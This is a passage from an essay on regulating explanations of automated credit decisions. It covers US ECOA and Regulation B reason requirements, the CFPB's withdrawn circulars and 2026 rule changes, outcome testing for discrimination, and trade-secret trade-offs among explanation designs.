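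These rates are easy to calculate, since the bank only has to run the model and the summary on past applications. Breaking them down by ethnicity or religion is harder because a bank may not have that information.

An error rate is little use in a letter to an individual. Rudin points out that if an explanation is right 90% of the time, the reader can't know whether hers is among the other 10%. But the bank can check by running both the model and the summary on her file. The law can therefore forbid the bank to send her a summary that gives a different result from the model in her case. It can require published error rates only for summaries meant for the public, auditors or the bank's staff.

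A low error rate also doesn't prove that the reasons are right. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it accused COMPAS of depending on race. ProPublica's simplified model used race, but COMPAS may use only facts correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

The law could require banks to measure errors in the reasons they give applicants, as well as in their predictions. A bank would take a random sample of its letters, change the fact that each letter names, and report how often the score failed to change as the letter implied. This would also work for language models. In a dispute, the bank might report that the model still refused the applicant in 30 of 100 runs after the bank removed the stated reason. The applicant might not know how to interpret that figure, but a court could weigh it. Rudin also suggests calling approximations "summaries of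 predictions" instead of explanations, which would only require a change of wording.

### Require specific and accurate reasons

American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as published by GovInfo, a statement of reasons is valid only if it "contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Under Regulation B, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days to answer a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. It can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

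The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, comes close to explicitly requiring faithfulness. It says the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must name every factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she can't see why it matters.

The commentary also covers decisions that a model and a person make together. If the model refuses an applicant, the reasons given must come from the model. If she passes the model but a loan officer refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score falls in a grey area and the officer refuses her, the reasons must come from both. This makes it harder for a lender to attribute a model's refusal to an officer's judgment.

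The rules do less to make explanations comprehensible. The commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most applicants could guess what that means, but someone who reads "number of accounts" may not know whether to open an account or close one.

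Two CFPB circulars applied these rules to newer technology. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) confirmed that lenders owe specific reasons even when complex algorithms prevent them from identifying the reasons accurately. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Complex Lending Algorithms Cannot Excuse Failure to Provide Specific Principal Reasons* (2022), the CFPB's view is that a lender breaks the rules if its system fails to produce an accurate and specific explanation for every decision. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) bars lenders from ticking the nearest reason on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if the real reason is not listed.

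The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency explains that it now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting back enforcement. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center counts 67 withdrawn documents and observes in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the agency does not question the content of any of them in the notice.

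In April 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three main changes, which took effect on 21 July. They concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not the statement of reasons. The accuracy requirement was still on the CFPB's website in August. In late 2026, American lenders must still give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons, and neither the Act nor Regulation B makes an exception for complex models. Lenders no longer have the CFPB's guidance that complexity is no excuse, and they face less enforcement from the bureau, but states and other federal agencies can still act, and applicants can sue.

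The main weakness of the American rules is that lenders can choose how to select the reasons. Besides the comparison with applicants who just passed, the commentary accepts one with all applicants, and the two can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets these points:

| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 12 | 20 | 22 |
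| Card use | 10 | 14 | 25 |

She lost more points on credit history than on card use (8 against 4) when compared with those who just passed, but more on card use (15 against 10) when compared with everyone. The notice could list both factors, but if there were dozens, the method of comparison would determine which ones she reads about. A legislator who copied the American rule could fix this by prescribing one method.

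The duty applies to language models too, although the commentary addresses only scoring systems and human judgment. A bank that cannot find out why its language model refused someone cannot write an accurate notice, and by the reasoning of the 2022 circular it should not use that model to refuse people. Nannini reports that the legal scholars Selbst and Powles suggest the GDPR similarly bars companies from using a system for which they cannot provide the required explanation. If authorities enforced this strictly, they would exclude many of the models Rudin wants to exclude.

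### Test the decisions instead

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors are right to use treatments that trials have shown to be effective, even if nobody knows how they work, and that medical AI should meet the same standard. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current methods cannot reliably explain a decision about an individual patient, and that thorough testing protects patients better.

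The comparison with medicine only partly fits lending. A hospital can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but a bank never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. It can, however, test whether it treats groups differently, and American lenders have done so for decades. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how this works:

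1. The lender rates each model by its risk of discrimination, which is higher the more directly the model affects customers.
2. Staff review the inputs, often with a red list of forbidden ones, a yellow list of doubtful ones and a green list of those clearly related to credit.
3. They check whether an input is so closely correlated with a characteristic such as race that it acts as a substitute.
4. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve loans or set prices, they test whether the results put a protected group at a disadvantage.

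In the study, every lender the law covered had a team for this work, but the details varied widely. Black and colleagues attribute much of the effort to supervision. Financial regulators can send examiners to inspect a lender without a complaint, whereas the federal agency for job discrimination depends almost entirely on complaints. Examiners on routine inspections can therefore find false letters that nobody has complained about.

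The legal basis for this testing is now less secure. According to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy*, the April 2026 rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for discriminatory results without intending to discriminate. The CFPB now says that the Act does not recognise such liability. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that it does, and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the new reading. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule guts the bureau's fair-lending enforcement.

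Outcome tests suit language models particularly well because an examiner needs only inputs and outputs. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists limits that critics have found in these tests. The tests make it hard to understand a system as a whole, can mislead if they are too simple, and don't show how to repair a model that fails.

For a woman refused credit, a good result on a discrimination test means only that the model is less likely to have treated her group unfairly. She can't learn from it that her file contains somebody else's debt, or that she should pay off a card before she applies again. If a test does find discrimination, it may show that the model approved too few women without showing whether it should have approved her.

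*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* proposes tests around one individual's case, which could help someone challenge a decision. An examiner would change facts in the person's file and see whether the decision changes. But this would help only because it would produce a counterfactual explanation of the decision, which is the kind of explanation outcome testing was supposed to replace.

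### What banks want, and what they want to keep secret

Evite and colleagues asked their interviewees to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Most treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before anyone considers using it. Some ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding largely decided whether staff would adopt the system, while cost and speed limited what was practical. The researchers give no average rankings because they used the exercise to start a discussion. The interviewees worked mostly in Europe and none took part as a refused customer, so "ease of understanding" mainly means ease for the bank's staff.

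Evite and colleagues suggest that regulators require firms to document in advance how they balance accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding for each audience. "Accuracy" mostly meant that the system's output was right, not that its explanation was faithful. The document would be useful to an examiner, but a bank could document its compromise carefully and still send letters that give false reasons for its decisions. If banks treat compliance as fixed, a legal duty of faithfulness is more likely to change their behaviour than an appeal to good practice.

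The designs also differ in how much they expose trade secrets:

| Design | What the bank has to reveal | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The whole model | Everyone it affects |
| Letter and record | The reasons; the data, model and procedure | The applicant; an authority or court |
| Stated error | Error rates; the means to check them | The public; an auditor |
| Specific reasons | Usually up to four factors | The applicant |
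| Outcome tests | Decisions, or access for test runs | An examiner |

A rule that requires readable models would also have to require companies to disclose them, since an applicant can no more read three secret rules than 250 decision trees. Rudin suspects that COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. Rudin also recognises that few companies could keep selling a model that fits on an index card, and suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

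Companies also argue that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a good credit score should improve only when the person becomes more creditworthy, so gaming it would do no harm. That argument holds when the score rewards paying off debts, but not when it relies on indirect signals. One of Evite and colleagues' interviewees described a project in Asia that scored customers partly on how often they logged in to the bank's app and used cash machines, and said the bank's credit card customers increased by 40%. If the bank published that model, people could raise their scores just by logging in more often, and the bank would probably have to drop the signal.

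Combining the letter with the record avoids most of this conflict, because the EU court's procedure for trade secrets already lets an official see information that the applicant may not see.

### Which designs fit together

Publishing a readable model makes some of the other duties easy to meet. The bank can derive each letter exactly from the scorecard, so it has no error to report. It still needs outcome tests, because a readable scorecard may use a postcode whose connection with ethnicity appears only in the results.

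For complex models, a rule could combine the American duty, which determines what the letter must contain, with the two-layer design, which lets an official check it. Rudin's weaker mandate could apply first, requiring a bank to show what it gains from a complex model before using one. Outcome tests could run alongside these requirements, as in the United States, where lenders have to send reasons whether or not their models pass.

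A stated error rate fits less easily with a duty to give accurate reasons. If the law allowed 5% of decision letters to be wrong, a bank that sent an applicant false reasons could reply that the applicant was among the 5%. The law should therefore allow a stated error rate only in general summaries, and require every letter to give its recipient accurate reasons.

That standard may be impossible to meet with a language model. Repeated runs show which facts tend to change the decision, but they can't rule out an influence that nobody tested. A legislator could accept repeated runs for small decisions, such as a €10 phone contract. For a mortgage, the legislator could require the bank to use the language model only to extract facts that the applicant can check, and to make the decision with a model that the bank can explain exactly.
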